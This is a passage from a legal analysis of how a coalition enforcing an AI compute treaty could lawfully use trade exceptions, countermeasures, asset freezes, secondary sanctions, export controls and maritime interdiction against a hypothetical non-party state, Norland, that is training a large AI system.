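- The member takes it in time of war or "other emergency in international relations".

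The article also permits a member to act on its UN Charter duties to maintain peace. If the Security Council ordered an embargo, the coalition could impose it without breaching WTO rules.

For decades the United States argued that each government could decide for itself whether the exception applied. A WTO panel rejected that view in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* in April 2019. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking its road and rail shipments to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel held that it could decide objectively whether an emergency existed. It described an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability around a state. Ordinary political or economic disagreements were not enough.

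The panel gave governments more freedom over the rest of the test. A member chooses its own essential security interests, as long as it does so in good faith, and its measures need only be a plausible way to protect them. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 plainly amounted to an emergency.

The United States lost under the same exception in December 2022. It had imposed tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium in 2018, arguing that cheap imports threatened industries its defence depended on. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye challenged the tariffs, and the panels found that worldwide overproduction of metal was not an emergency in international relations. The US government replied that the WTO had no authority to second-guess its national security decisions and that it would not remove the tariffs.

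The result for Norland would depend on the facts at the time of the embargo. The military clause would apply if Norland's armed forces were going to use the data centre, but probably not if a company wanted it for a commercial chatbot. To prove an emergency, the coalition would need evidence of a real crisis with Norland. In 2020, a third panel accepted Saudi Arabia's cutting of all diplomatic and economic ties with Qatar as proof of an emergency. Norland would answer that the coalition had itself created any crisis by threatening the data centre, and a panel might treat that as a question of good faith.

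An embargo on AI processors would easily pass the plausibility test once an emergency existed. The draft's wider controls on 28-nanometre chips might not, because withholding parts for home routers seems unlikely to prevent superintelligence.

GATT Article XX(b), which permits measures necessary to protect human life and does not require an emergency, deserves more attention than supporters of a ban have given it. In 2001 the WTO's Appellate Body upheld France's ban on asbestos under this article and said that a government need not follow majority scientific opinion when it sets health policy. That would help a coalition whose fears many experts reject. But Article XX forbids arbitrary discrimination between countries in similar conditions. In 1998 the Appellate Body faulted the United States for demanding that shrimp-exporting countries copy its programme for protecting turtles, and it later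 accepted a revised version that allowed comparable programmes. A clause like Article 4, paragraph 8 of the Montreal Protocol, which allows trade with non-parties that comply with the treaty's controls, would therefore strengthen the coalition's legal case as well as its diplomatic one.

The other option is a waiver of WTO duties. In 2003 the WTO granted one to a group of members so that they could ban trade in rough diamonds with countries outside the Kimberley Process, a scheme to stop trade in diamonds that finance wars. Members normally grant waivers by consensus, which Norland could block, but the rules also allow a three-quarters vote.

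Even a strong complaint would do little to help Norland in time. Norland would normally have to spend 60 days in consultations before it could request a panel, or 20 days in an urgent case. Ukraine waited more than two and a half years for its ruling. WTO remedies usually apply only to the future, so Norland would receive no compensation for chips it had failed to get.

The losing side can then stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing "into the void". The WTO's Appellate Body needs three judges to hear a case, and it has lacked them since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. The United States appealed the steel and aluminium rulings this way in January 2023. More than 50 WTO members, including China, the European Union, Britain and Japan, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. If Norland joined that arrangement, it could get a final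 ruling against China, but not against the United States, which has not joined it.

### What a countermeasure requires

If no exception applies, a coalition member might argue that it can break its promise to Norland because Norland broke the law first. Courts accept this argument in principle. Chatham House, a British research institute, notes that the ICJ recognised America's right to take countermeasures after Iran endorsed the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. Articles 49 to 54 of the 2001 articles set out the conditions for countermeasures.

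A countermeasure is lawful only in response to a prior breach, and Norland's refusal to sign the treaty is not one, however dangerous the run may be. States have no general duty to join treaties. The International Court of Justice said in 1986 that no rules limit a state's level of armaments except those it has accepted, "by treaty or otherwise". The coalition would therefore have to prove that Norland breached some other duty, most plausibly the duty to prevent harm to other states. If a court later found that Norland broke no rule, the state that took the countermeasure would be the wrongdoer, even if it had acted in good faith.

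A member that broke the AI treaty would be more exposed to countermeasures than Norland. Article 42 treats a breach as injuring every other party to a treaty if each party's performance depends on all the others', as in a disarmament agreement, so every other member could take countermeasures.

Before taking countermeasures, the injured state must demand that the other state comply, announce its decision to take them and offer to negotiate. It can do all three on the same day. Article 52 also permits urgent steps before the announcement, such as a temporary freeze on assets that the other state could move within hours.

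A countermeasure excuses a state for breaking an obligation only if it owed that obligation to the state that committed the original breach. Other people may lose business as a result, but a countermeasure cannot take away their own rights. Mexico taxed drinks sweetened with corn syrup and called the tax a response to American breaches of a trade agreement. In 2008 an arbitration tribunal held that an American-owned syrup producer had its own rights as an investor, which the alleged American breaches could not remove. Norland's companies might win similar claims if an investment treaty protected their investments in a coalition state.

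A state's response must be proportionate to the injury, but the two need not match exactly. In 1978 France stopped Pan Am from switching passengers to a smaller aircraft in London on the way to Paris, and the United States ordered Air France to stop flying to Los Angeles. Arbitrators accepted the harsher American response because an important principle of aviation policy was at stake. When Hungary abandoned a joint dam project, Czechoslovakia diverted most of the Danube into its own canal. The ICJ held in 1997 that this was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common river.

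**Reversibility.** A state must choose, as far as possible, a measure it can undo, and it must stop once the other state complies. It can normally undo a freeze on money, but not the destruction of chips.

No countermeasure may involve force, violate fundamental human rights or breach a peremptory norm. Diplomats and embassies remain protected. A state must suspend its countermeasures if the breach has ended and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides.

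A state probably could not justify a chip embargo as a countermeasure if the embargo failed under the WTO's exceptions. WTO members have agreed to obtain authorisation before they retaliate for breaches of WTO rules, and *Countermeasures* cites that system as a special regime that can displace the general law. It is less settled whether the system also prevents retaliation for breaches of other rules, such as the duty to prevent harm.

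### States that Norland has not injured

Most coalition members would struggle to show that Norland had injured them in particular, so they would have to claim a right to act on behalf of everyone. International law does not clearly give them that right.

The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that even if Nicaragua had unlawfully intervened in El Salvador, only El Salvador could have taken countermeasures, and the United States could not take them in its place. In 2000, the International Law Commission considered recognising a wider right that would let uninjured states take countermeasures. James Crawford, who oversaw the last stage of the Commission's work on the articles, called the subject "extremely controversial", according to Dawidowicz's *Third-party countermeasures*. The Commission settled on Article 54, which preserves the right of uninjured states to take "lawful measures"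 but leaves open whether these include countermeasures.

The Commission had found some examples of uninjured states breaking treaties to pressure a wrongdoer. In 1981 Western governments suspended Polish and Soviet airlines' landing rights after Poland imposed martial law, ignoring the procedures in their air treaties. European countries banned Argentine imports in 1982, at Britain's request, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands. In 1998 Britain first planned to give Yugoslavia the year's notice that their air treaty required, then stopped flights at once and said that President Milošević had forfeited his right to notice because of his human rights record. But other governments in similar situations relied on a "fundamental change of circumstances" and claimed no right to countermeasures. The Commission called the practice sparse and found no clearly recognised entitlement for uninjured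 states to take countermeasures.

The response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine is much larger. Since February 2022, the European Union, the United States and their allies have frozen roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, about two-thirds of it at Euroclear, a Belgian securities depository. Supporters of a wider right treat the freeze as powerful new evidence, but few of the governments involved have publicly called it a countermeasure, which makes it harder to show that they believed the law gave them such a right.

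Governments have also been cautious about keeping the frozen Russian money. Since 2024 the EU has sent Ukraine most of the profits that Euroclear earns on it, arguing that those profits do not belong to Russia. In December 2025 EU governments extended the freeze indefinitely but could not agree to use the assets themselves to fund a loan to Ukraine. Belgium feared the legal and financial consequences, so the governments decided to borrow €90 billion instead.

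The Russian case would give the coalition only limited support. Ukraine was an obvious victim that asked for help, and the ban on aggression is a duty owed to every state. With Norland there might be no victim yet, and no court has decided whether the duty to prevent harm from AI is also owed to every state. If one state could show that it was injured, the others would have the safer option of helping it take its own countermeasures. Chatham House (2024) concludes that they may do so if their help breaks no other rule.

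### Freezing Norland's reserves

Suppose Norland's central bank keeps $6 billion in a neighbouring coalition state, whose power grid is connected to Norland's. The neighbour wants to freeze the money on the day training begins.

International law gives central bank reserves strong immunity from foreign courts. Lawyers disagree about whether that immunity also prevents a government from freezing the reserves by decree, but a cautious neighbour would assume that it does and look for a justification. If Norland has done nothing except decline to sign the AI treaty, the neighbour cannot justify the freeze as a countermeasure. The freeze would then put the neighbour in breach, and Norland could respond with proportionate countermeasures of its own, such as suspending payments it owed the neighbour under a treaty.

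The position would change if the neighbour had sent Norland credible evidence that the system could attack the shared grid, and Norland had refused to assess the risk. The neighbour could then plausibly claim that Norland had broken its duty of care and that the breach directly affected the neighbour. Provided it had already demanded an assessment in writing, the neighbour could freeze the account at once, notify Norland the same day and offer talks. Freezing part of the $6 billion would be easier to defend as proportionate than freezing all of it, and the order should exempt payments for food and medicine. The neighbour would have to keep the money intact and could not spend it on AI safety research.

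The neighbour also could not require Norland to sign the treaty as a condition of releasing the money. A state may use countermeasures only to press another state to meet the duty it has broken and repair any harm, and Norland has no duty to join the treaty or respect its ceiling. If the missing assessment was the only breach, and Norland completed a proper one on day 40, the neighbour would have to unfreeze the account even if the training continued.

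## Penalising firms in other countries that deal with a non-party

Norland has ordered its 5,000 extra chips from a reseller in another country. The coalition's refusal to sell will not stop that order unless the reseller refuses too. A coalition member might therefore threaten to penalise the reseller, the bank that handles the payment, or a foreign cloud company that rents computing time to Norland. Lawyers call these penalties secondary sanctions, to distinguish them from primary sanctions, which limit only the sanctioning state's own trade with its target. *Secondary Sanctions* (Ruys and Ryngaert, 2020) explains that governments use them to prevent backfilling, in which foreign firms take over the business that domestic firms had to give up.

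People use the term for three different measures:

- **Denial of access.** The United States forbids American banks and companies to deal with the reseller, which loses the American market and the use of the dollar.
- **Punishment for conduct abroad.** The United States fines the reseller, or prosecutes its managers, for a sale they made in another country.
- **Re-export control.** The United States requires a licence to move a chip between two foreign countries because its makers used American technology.

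American lawyers tend to reserve the term "secondary sanctions" for denial of access. They class fines as enforcement of primary sanctions, on the theory that the conduct had some link to the United States. Ruys and Ryngaert apply the term to all three measures because each aims to regulate trade between foreign countries. Each measure's legality has to be judged separately, because an order to American banks takes effect in the United States, while a fine for a foreign sale may not.

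### Grounds for regulating conduct abroad

A state needs jurisdiction to make rules for people's conduct. Governments generally accept the following grounds for it, though they disagree about how far some extend.

| Ground | What it covers | Possible use against Norland's suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Conduct wholly or partly inside the state | A payment that passes through New York |
| Nationality | The state's own citizens and companies, wherever they are | An American manager at the reseller |
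| Effects | Foreign conduct with direct, substantial and foreseeable effects inside the state | Harm from the finished AI system, if anyone could show that the chips led to it |
| Protection of vital interests | A few threats to the state itself, such as spying or forging its currency | Helping to build a system that might destroy the state |

A company normally has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated, so a subsidiary that an American firm incorporates abroad is foreign. The effects ground is the most disputed. American courts developed it in the 1940s to deal with foreign price-fixing, and the EU's highest court accepted a version of it for competition law in 2017.

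Jurisdiction to make a rule does not include authority to enforce it abroad. The United States could charge the reseller's director with a crime, but its agents could not arrest her in her own country without that government's consent. They could instead wait for her to travel abroad. In December 2018 Canada arrested Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, at Vancouver airport on an American warrant connected with business in Iran.

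The *Lotus* case of 1927 is the classic authority for a broad view of jurisdiction. A French ship, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people from the Turkish ship. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the officer who had been on watch. France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law permitting the prosecution. The judges of the Permanent Court of International Justice split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The Court held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without permission, but has "a wide measure of discretion" to apply its laws to events abroad unless a rule forbids it. The judges also treated the Turkish ship as if it were Turkish territory, so they could have reached the same result without that broad presumption.

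Many lawyers now think the *Lotus* presumption is out of date. A 1958 convention reversed the case's result for collisions, leaving such prosecutions to the flag state or the officer's own state. In 2002 three judges of the International Court of Justice called the *Lotus* statement the "high water mark of laissez-faire in international relations". According to the American Law Institute's 2018 summary of the law, a state must have a "genuine connection" to what it regulates. Governments that regulate conduct abroad nearly always claim such a connection, which they would not need to do if they could rely on *Lotus* alone.

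On the *Lotus* view, the reseller's country would have to find a rule forbidding an American fine, whereas on the modern view the United States would have to show that it has a sufficient link to the sale. A coalition that wants its measures to survive a legal challenge should assume that the modern view applies.

### Closing a market to foreign firms

The best argument for denying foreign companies access is that they have no general right to it. Under the Iran Sanctions Act, the American government must impose at least five of twelve penalties on foreign firms that do certain business with Iran. The penalties include refusing them export licences, federal contracts, visas for their executives and bank loans above $10 million a year. Ruys and Ryngaert point out that these measures bind people in the United States, which has jurisdiction over them by territory and nationality. They compare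 the measures to a state closing its ports to ships that fished illegally on the high seas. The state is reacting to conduct outside its territory, but it regulates only its own harbour. They conclude that such measures are presumptively lawful under the rules on jurisdiction, unless a treaty promises access.

Opponents answer that this amounts to regulation. The reseller would lose the American market only because of a sale to Norland, and could get it back by cancelling the sale. A fine of $100 million and the loss of business worth $100 million give it much the same reason to obey. Few international banks could survive without dollars, so they hardly have a choice. The penalty is also meant to override the policy of the reseller's own government, which allows the sale. Ruys, Ryngaert and Rodríguez Silvestre (2024) examine whether such pressure can amount to unlawful coercion of the other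 state.

The argument that such penalties are lawful is stronger. In 1986 the International Court of Justice did not treat even a complete American trade ban on Nicaragua as unlawful intervention in its affairs, so a refusal to deal with one company is unlikely to count as unlawful intervention. Opponents have a better case when the United States freezes money the reseller holds in New York, because the freeze deprives the reseller of its own property as well as future business. The United States still has jurisdiction because the money is there, but the reseller might have a claim under an investment treaty.

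A state can deter foreign firms without fining them, by threatening to cut off their access to its financial system. In December 2023 the United States threatened to close the American accounts of foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Over the following months, banks in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates delayed or refused many Russian payments.

### BNP Paribas and the dollar

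A state needs a closer link to the conduct to fine a foreign firm. In June 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to breaking American sanctions and agreed to pay about $8.9 billion. Between 2004 and 2012 it had moved more than $8.8 billion through the American financial system for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. French law allowed much of this business.

The United States claimed jurisdiction because the payments passed through American banks. Two foreign banks usually settle a dollar payment through accounts at banks in the United States, known as correspondent accounts. When BNP's Geneva branch paid dollars for a Sudanese client, a bank in New York debited one account and credited another. American law forbade this step, which took place on American territory. BNP's staff had also removed clients' names from payment messages so that American banks would not block the transfers.

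Ruys and Ryngaert consider payment in dollars too weak a link to justify American jurisdiction in most cases, since the buyer, the seller and the goods may all be outside the United States. Nagel (2023), in *Unilateral Extraterritorial Sanctions*, also argues that American measures of this kind go beyond the traditional grounds of jurisdiction. Their objection is persuasive for an honest payment whose only link to the United States is the dollar, but weaker for BNP, whose staff deceived people in New York. No court tested the theory that using dollars creates jurisdiction, because the bank pleaded guilty. The French president, François Hollande, protested that the penalty was disproportionate, which is a narrower complaint than saying that the United States had no jurisdiction.

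### The foreign direct product rule

The United States also claims control over chips that never enter its territory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports for the US Commerce Department, does this through the foreign direct product rule. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* set out the tests for the product and the technology. A lawyer would apply the rule to an AI chip as follows:

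1. **Product.** Check whether the chip is on the American list of advanced processors, or the computer containing it is on the list of advanced computers. An H100 is on the list.
2. **Technology.** Check whether the chip is the direct product of listed American technology or software, such as design software. It is enough if the factory used essential equipment, including testing equipment, that is itself a product of such technology. TSMC's factories use American machines, so their AI chips meet this test.
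3. **Destination.** Check where the chip is going. The rule used to cover only certain countries and companies with headquarters or parents in some of them. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025 extended it to the whole world.
4. **Licence.** Check whether this particular shipment needs a licence. A chip can be under American control without needing one.

On 19 November 2026, BIS withdrew most of the January 2025 rule but kept its worldwide scope, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis. Sending advanced chips to more than 40 countries, including China and Russia, requires a licence. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that buyers there would pass chips on. Companies with American headquarters are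 exempt in those five countries if they meet reporting conditions. The commerce secretary can add other countries, so Washington could require a licence for Norland within days. The regulation uses the term "Super Intelligence" throughout because a presidential order substituted it for "artificial intelligence", and the term does not refer to the superintelligence that the treaty would ban.

The November rule also covers cloud computing. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Foreign companies could therefore rent chips they could not import. The new rule requires a licence for chips in any data centre that will provide a significant amount of computing to companies from Macau or countries under an American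 arms embargo, including China. The requirement also applies if the data centre takes on such customers after buying the chips. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

BIS defines a significant amount by a performance score, and its threshold of 12 million equals about 760 H100s. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed, that many chips would pass the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations in 38 days. If the United States extended the rule to Norland unchanged, a cloud company could stay just under the threshold and still help Norland exceed the ceiling.

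BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an unlawful sale and cut it off from American technology, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. In April 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei more than 7 million foreign-made hard drives covered by an earlier version of the rule. Seagate runs its business largely from California, so the case does not show that other governments would accept a fine on a wholly foreign reseller.

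European governments rejected the theory behind the rule when President Reagan used it in 1982. He banned foreign companies from supplying the Soviet gas pipeline with equipment made using American technology. The European Community replied that goods and technology have no nationality, so their origin gives a state no jurisdiction over the people who later control them. That September a Dutch court ordered Sensor, a Dutch subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver equipment for the Soviet Union despite the American ban. The judge found that none of the accepted grounds for jurisdiction allowed the United States to ban the sale. Reagan withdrew the measures in November.

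The United States has a partial answer, since it may refuse to supply technology to companies that will not accept conditions on its use. A buyer that agrees to those conditions has little reason to object when the supplier enforces them. But a company's promise to a supplier does not bind its government, and a later buyer may not have agreed to any conditions.

The dispute largely disappears when the other government adopts the control as its own law, because a government undoubtedly has jurisdiction over companies on its own territory. Taiwan plans to align its export rules with the American rule under a trade agreement, as Chuang (2026) reports in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*. In September 2024 the Netherlands replaced the United States as the licensing authority for some of ASML's older lithography machines.

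### Blocking laws and counter-sanctions

The European Union adopted a blocking statute in 1996, after Congress authorised penalties on foreign companies that did business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute forbids European companies from complying with listed American laws, prevents judgments based on those laws from taking effect in the EU, and lets companies sue to recover their losses.

The EU's blocking statute, which forbids European firms to comply with the foreign sanctions it lists, accomplished little after the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. The EU added the renewed American sanctions to the list that August, but Renault, Citroën and Siemens were among the companies that dropped projects in Iran. EU exports to Iran fell by more than half between 2017 and 2019. In 2019 Britain, France and Germany created INSTEX, a company meant to let European firms trade with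 Iran without dollars. It completed one transaction before they closed it in 2023.

European companies feared losing the American market more than a European penalty. The EU's highest court made the statute somewhat easier to enforce in December 2021, in a case about Deutsche Telekom's cancellation of an Iranian bank's telephone contracts. If the evidence suggests that a company cancelled a contract to obey American sanctions, it must prove that it had another reason. But the judges added that national courts must consider whether keeping the contract would cause the company disproportionate losses.

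China has stronger defences. In January 2021 its commerce ministry gave itself the power to forbid compliance with foreign laws that improperly restrict Chinese companies' trade with other countries. A law adopted that June lets China penalise people who help make or carry out foreign sanctions against it, and lets Chinese companies sue those who apply them. The government issued detailed regulations under that law in March 2025.

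China and the EU have also adopted measures like those they protest against. In October 2025 China announced that foreign companies would need its licence to export some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 percent or more of the goods' value. The plan closely resembled the American rule on chips. In November China suspended the plan for a year as part of a trade truce with the United States. The EU put two Chinese banks on its Russia sanctions list in July 2025, and China retaliated against two Lithuanian banks in August.

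### Whether protest changes the law

In June 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 116 to 51, with 6 abstentions, to mark an annual day against unilateral coercive measures. The Assembly's yearly resolution on the American embargo of Cuba has usually won more support. In it, the Assembly objects specifically to the extraterritorial effects of American law and asks states to repeal such measures, as Xinhua's *U.S. embargo on Cuba draws overwhelming UN condemnation for 34th straight year* (2026) reports.

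| Year | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 59 | 3 | 71 |
| 2015 | 191 | 2 | 0 |
| 2024 | 187 | 2 | 1 |
| 2025 | 165 | 7 | 12 |
| 2026 | 130 | 17 | 25 |

The number of votes for ending the US embargo on Cuba in October 2026 was the lowest in about 30 years, according to Euronews' *Support for UN vote to end US embargo on Cuba falls* (2026). American restrictions on fuel had made the embargo harsher since the previous vote, so the drop is unlikely to mean that governments now consider it lawful. Global Issues' *Backing for UN call to end Cuba embargo falls to 20-year low* (2026) links the yearly totals to changes in relations between Washington and Havana.

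These votes have not created a customary rule against unilateral sanctions. Ruys and Ryngaert cite research by Alexandra Hofer, who found a clear divide between Western and other states and concluded that the resolutions did not meet the test for custom. The conduct of China and the EU makes a general ban even harder to prove. Governments also do not always object in legal terms. A British law of 1980 described American measures as damaging to trade but did not call them unlawful, whereas the EU based its blocking statute on the view that they broke international law.

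Protest still has some legal effect. If a state can punish foreign conduct only when it has an accepted link to that conduct, widespread objection prevents weak links, such as the origin of a chip's technology, from becoming accepted. Protest has much less effect when a state denies a firm access to its market, because the state needs no new rule to control its own market. Refusing to deal with the reseller is therefore probably lawful, though unpopular, but a fine based only on the use of American technology is probably unlawful.

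### Reaching Norland's suppliers

Suppose the reseller's government allows the $150 million sale of the 5,000 chips. A cloud company in another country has also agreed to rent Norland computing time on H100s it already owns. The United States has forbidden all help with the training run.

| Target | Measures with a sound legal basis | Measures open to serious challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Reseller | Forbidding American companies to deal with it | Fining it for the sale because of the chips' technology |
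| Bank that clears the payment through New York | Blocking the payment there | Fining the bank for its part in the deal outside the United States |
| Bank that settles in another currency abroad | Closing its dollar accounts | Any fine |
| Cloud company | Refusing to sell it more chips | Regulating its use of the chips it has |

American law would permit a fine of up to $300 million on the reseller, twice the price of the chips. If the reseller had no staff or property in coalition countries, the United States would struggle to collect the fine. Cutting off the reseller's future supplies would be more practical, since a company that sells advanced chips depends on American designs. That threat would probably not deter a shell company that Norland had set up for this one order.

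The bank is easiest to penalise if the reseller insists on being paid in dollars. A fine would have a fairly strong basis if the bank hid Norland's name, as BNP hid its clients' names. If the parties paid in another currency outside the United States, no part of the payment would take place on American territory.

The United States has the weakest link to the cloud company, a foreign firm whose chips are already abroad. Washington could apply its data-centre rule to Norland's customers, but the company's government could object, as the Europeans did in 1982, that a state has no jurisdiction over how goods are later used just because they originated there.

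The coalition might therefore rely on the protection of vital interests, which requires no American territory, money or nationals. In the Sensor case, the Dutch judge accepted this ground for threats to a state's security but held that it did not cover American foreign policy. A credible threat of human extinction would fit this ground much better. The United States would need evidence that this run was dangerous, and the company could reply that many American developers exceed the same ceiling. The company could also cite BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which allows case-by-case approval of sales to China of chips more capable than the H100.

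If the Security Council ordered an embargo, the suppliers' governments would have to stop the chip sale and the rental themselves. Neither China's blocking rules nor the EU's blocking statute would excuse a failure to do so, because duties under the UN Charter take precedence.

The embargo would not automatically authorise the United States to fine foreign companies. The Council usually orders each state to prevent supplies from its territory, by its nationals or on its ships and aircraft. If the reseller's government ignored the order, that government would be in breach, but the United States would still need a link to the sale to fine the reseller. The Council could act against the reseller directly by naming it and ordering every state to freeze its assets, as it has done with companies that supplied North Korea's weapons programmes.

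## Stopping shipments of AI chips at sea, in port and in the air

If the reseller and its government both ignore the coalition, Norland's 5,000 chips will ship, and a coalition member may want to stop them on the way. Interdiction means stopping, searching or seizing cargo in transit. Whether it is lawful depends mainly on where the cargo is and which country registered the ship or aircraft, and little on how dangerous the cargo is.

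The United Nations' *Convention on the Law of the Sea* (1982) contains most of the rules for ships. The United States has never joined it but treats the convention's navigation rules as customary law.

### In port

A port is part of a state's territory, so the state can search a merchant ship there without anyone's consent. If the ship carrying Norland's chips stopped at a coalition port for fuel, customs officers could open the containers and hold the chips under national law, whatever flag the ship flew. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates searched the *ANL Australia*, a ship registered in the Bahamas, and found North Korean weapons bound for Iran that the ship's papers described as machine parts.

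The port state's other treaties may still limit what it can do. The GATT gives WTO members' goods freedom of transit, so holding chips in transit would need one of the exceptions that an embargo needs. Warships also keep their immunity in a foreign port. In October 2012 Ghana detained an Argentine navy ship at the request of Argentina's creditors, and in December an international tribunal ordered Ghana to release it. Norland could send its navy to collect the chips or, more simply, hire a ship that did not need to call at a coalition port.

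### Passing through territorial waters

A state is sovereign in its territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from its coast. Foreign ships still have a right of innocent passage there, which means they may sail through as long as they do not harm the state's peace, good order or security. Article 19 of the Convention lists activities that make passage harmful, such as weapons practice, spying and fishing, but it does not list carrying computer chips.

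The coalition could argue that delivering equipment for a superintelligence threatens the security of every coast the ship passes. The United States would find this awkward to argue, because in 1989 it signed a joint statement with the Soviet Union that called the Article 19 list of non-innocent activities exhaustive. Article 24 is a greater obstacle, because it forbids a coastal state to discriminate against "ships carrying cargoes to, from or on behalf of any State", and a rule that turned back chips bound for Norland would discriminate in this way.

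The coastal state has more power if the ship is heading for one of its ports, because Article 25 lets it enforce the port's entry conditions before the ship arrives. It can also investigate a crime committed on board during the passage if the consequences reach its territory. A coalition member might try to use that power by making it a crime to carry chips to a non-party, but the law would still single out ships by the destination of their cargo. The coastal state has less power in international straits, where it may not suspend passage at all.

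### On the high seas

Further out, a ship is normally under the exclusive authority of its flag state. Part VII of the Convention allows a warship to board a foreign merchant ship without that state's consent only if it reasonably suspects one of five things:

- piracy
- slave trading
- unauthorised broadcasting, if the warship's state has jurisdiction over it
- that the ship has no nationality
- that the ship really has the same nationality as the warship

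These grounds come from Article 110 and also apply in the exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. None of them covers dangerous cargo, not even nuclear weapons. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the boarding state must pay for any loss.

The coalition therefore needs the consent of the flag state, the third country where the ship carrying Norland's chips is registered. It would need this consent even if it proved that Norland had breached its duty to prevent harm, because a countermeasure against Norland cannot override the rights of a flag state that has done nothing wrong.

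Countermeasures against a ship under Norland's own flag may not involve force. In June 2000, patrol boats from Suriname ordered an oil rig working for Guyana to leave disputed waters within 12 hours or face the consequences. An arbitration tribunal held in 2007 that this was a threat of force, which Suriname could not justify as a countermeasure. The same objection would apply if a coalition warship threatened Norland's ship in similar terms.

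The best-known example of these rules is the *So San*, a ship coming from North Korea that a Spanish frigate stopped in the Arabian Sea in December 2002 at the request of the United States. The ship flew no flag, so the Spanish had grounds to board. They found 15 Scud missiles under sacks of cement. Yemen said it had bought them legally, and the United States let the delivery go ahead. A White House spokesman said there was authority to stop and search the ship, but no clear authority to seize missiles that Yemen was entitled to buy.

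Norland could make the same argument about its chips. No rule forbids it to buy them, and they are ordinary commercial goods, unlike missiles.

### The Proliferation Security Initiative

President Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) in May 2003, five months after the *So San* incident. It is meant to stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the missiles that carry them, and related materials. Governments join by endorsing a short statement of principles, which they apply as far as their own laws and international law permit. They agree to search their own ships and aircraft, inspect suspect cargo in their ports, exchange intelligence, and seriously consider any request to board a ship under their flag.

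The principles of September 2003 did not create law or a new organisation, as the Arms Control Association's *Proliferation Security Initiative* explains. Endorsing them gives a government's warships no new right to board. The benefit is practical, since officials who have trained together know whom to call and what permission to ask for. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)*, many observers consider the approach successful, but early critics warned that its effectiveness would be hard to measure.

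The Proliferation Security Initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024) names 116 states, including Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which have the three largest ship registries. China, India, Indonesia and Pakistan are not on the list. China has questioned whether the initiative's boardings are legal, and Indonesia, an archipelago crossed by major shipping routes, has raised concerns about its sovereignty. Russia had similar doubts about stopping cargo in transit before it joined in May 2004, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Joins Proliferation Security Initiative*. Russia is not on the 2024 list.

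China's absence matters for Norland's case because China helps lead the coalition there and would have to support a practice whose legality it has questioned for two decades.

Supporters of the initiative often cite the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship registered in Antigua and Barbuda. In October 2003 American and British intelligence learned that it was carrying centrifuge parts for Libya's secret nuclear programme. At Germany's request, the owner diverted the ship to the Italian port of Taranto, where inspectors removed the parts, so nobody had to board it at sea. American officials later disagreed about whether the operation was part of the initiative. Libya renounced its weapons programme that December, but secret talks had begun before the seizure, so it is hard to know how much the seizure contributed.

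### Consent arranged in advance

Article 110 makes an exception for powers conferred by treaty, so flag states can agree to boardings in advance. Since 2004 the United States has made such agreements with eleven flag states, including the three with the largest registries. Under the agreement with Liberia, American officers must ask before boarding a Liberian ship, but they may board if Liberia does not answer within two hours. Liberia keeps authority over the ship and its cargo unless it waives that authority.

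A flag state's permission may not be enough in practice to get a ship searched. In May 2011 an American destroyer approached the *Light*, a ship registered in Belize that Washington suspected of carrying North Korean missile technology to Myanmar. Belize agreed to a search, but the captain refused to let the Americans on board. They did not force their way on, and the ship eventually turned back to North Korea.

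A 2005 protocol to the main treaty on violence at sea, in force since 2010, made it a crime to transport nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or certain equipment for making them, if the carrier knows what the goods are for. It sets out a procedure for boarding ships but requires the flag state's consent. A state can declare in advance that no reply within four hours counts as consent, or it can give general permission.

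Neither the American agreements nor the protocol would ordinarily cover Norland's order, because they concern weapons of mass destruction. Liberia could still consent to a search for AI chips, but its silence would not count as permission. The coalition could put a similar procedure for chips into the AI treaty, but it would cover only ships registered in member countries.

### What the Security Council has allowed

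The Security Council can override the flag state's authority, but it has rarely done so. In early 2004, the United States wanted a resolution calling on states to interdict illegal shipments, as part of an effort to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors. China objected because the wording could have given the Council's support to boarding ships at sea without the flag state's consent. The United States removed that wording to secure China's vote. The final text, Resolution 1540, calls only for "cooperative action", consistent with international law, to prevent trafficking.

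The resolutions on North Korea go further but still require the flag state's consent for inspections on the high seas. Resolution 1874 of June 2009 allows inspections where a state has "reasonable grounds" to suspect a prohibited cargo, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. If the flag state refuses an inspection on the high seas, it must send the ship to a convenient port, where local officials will inspect the cargo.

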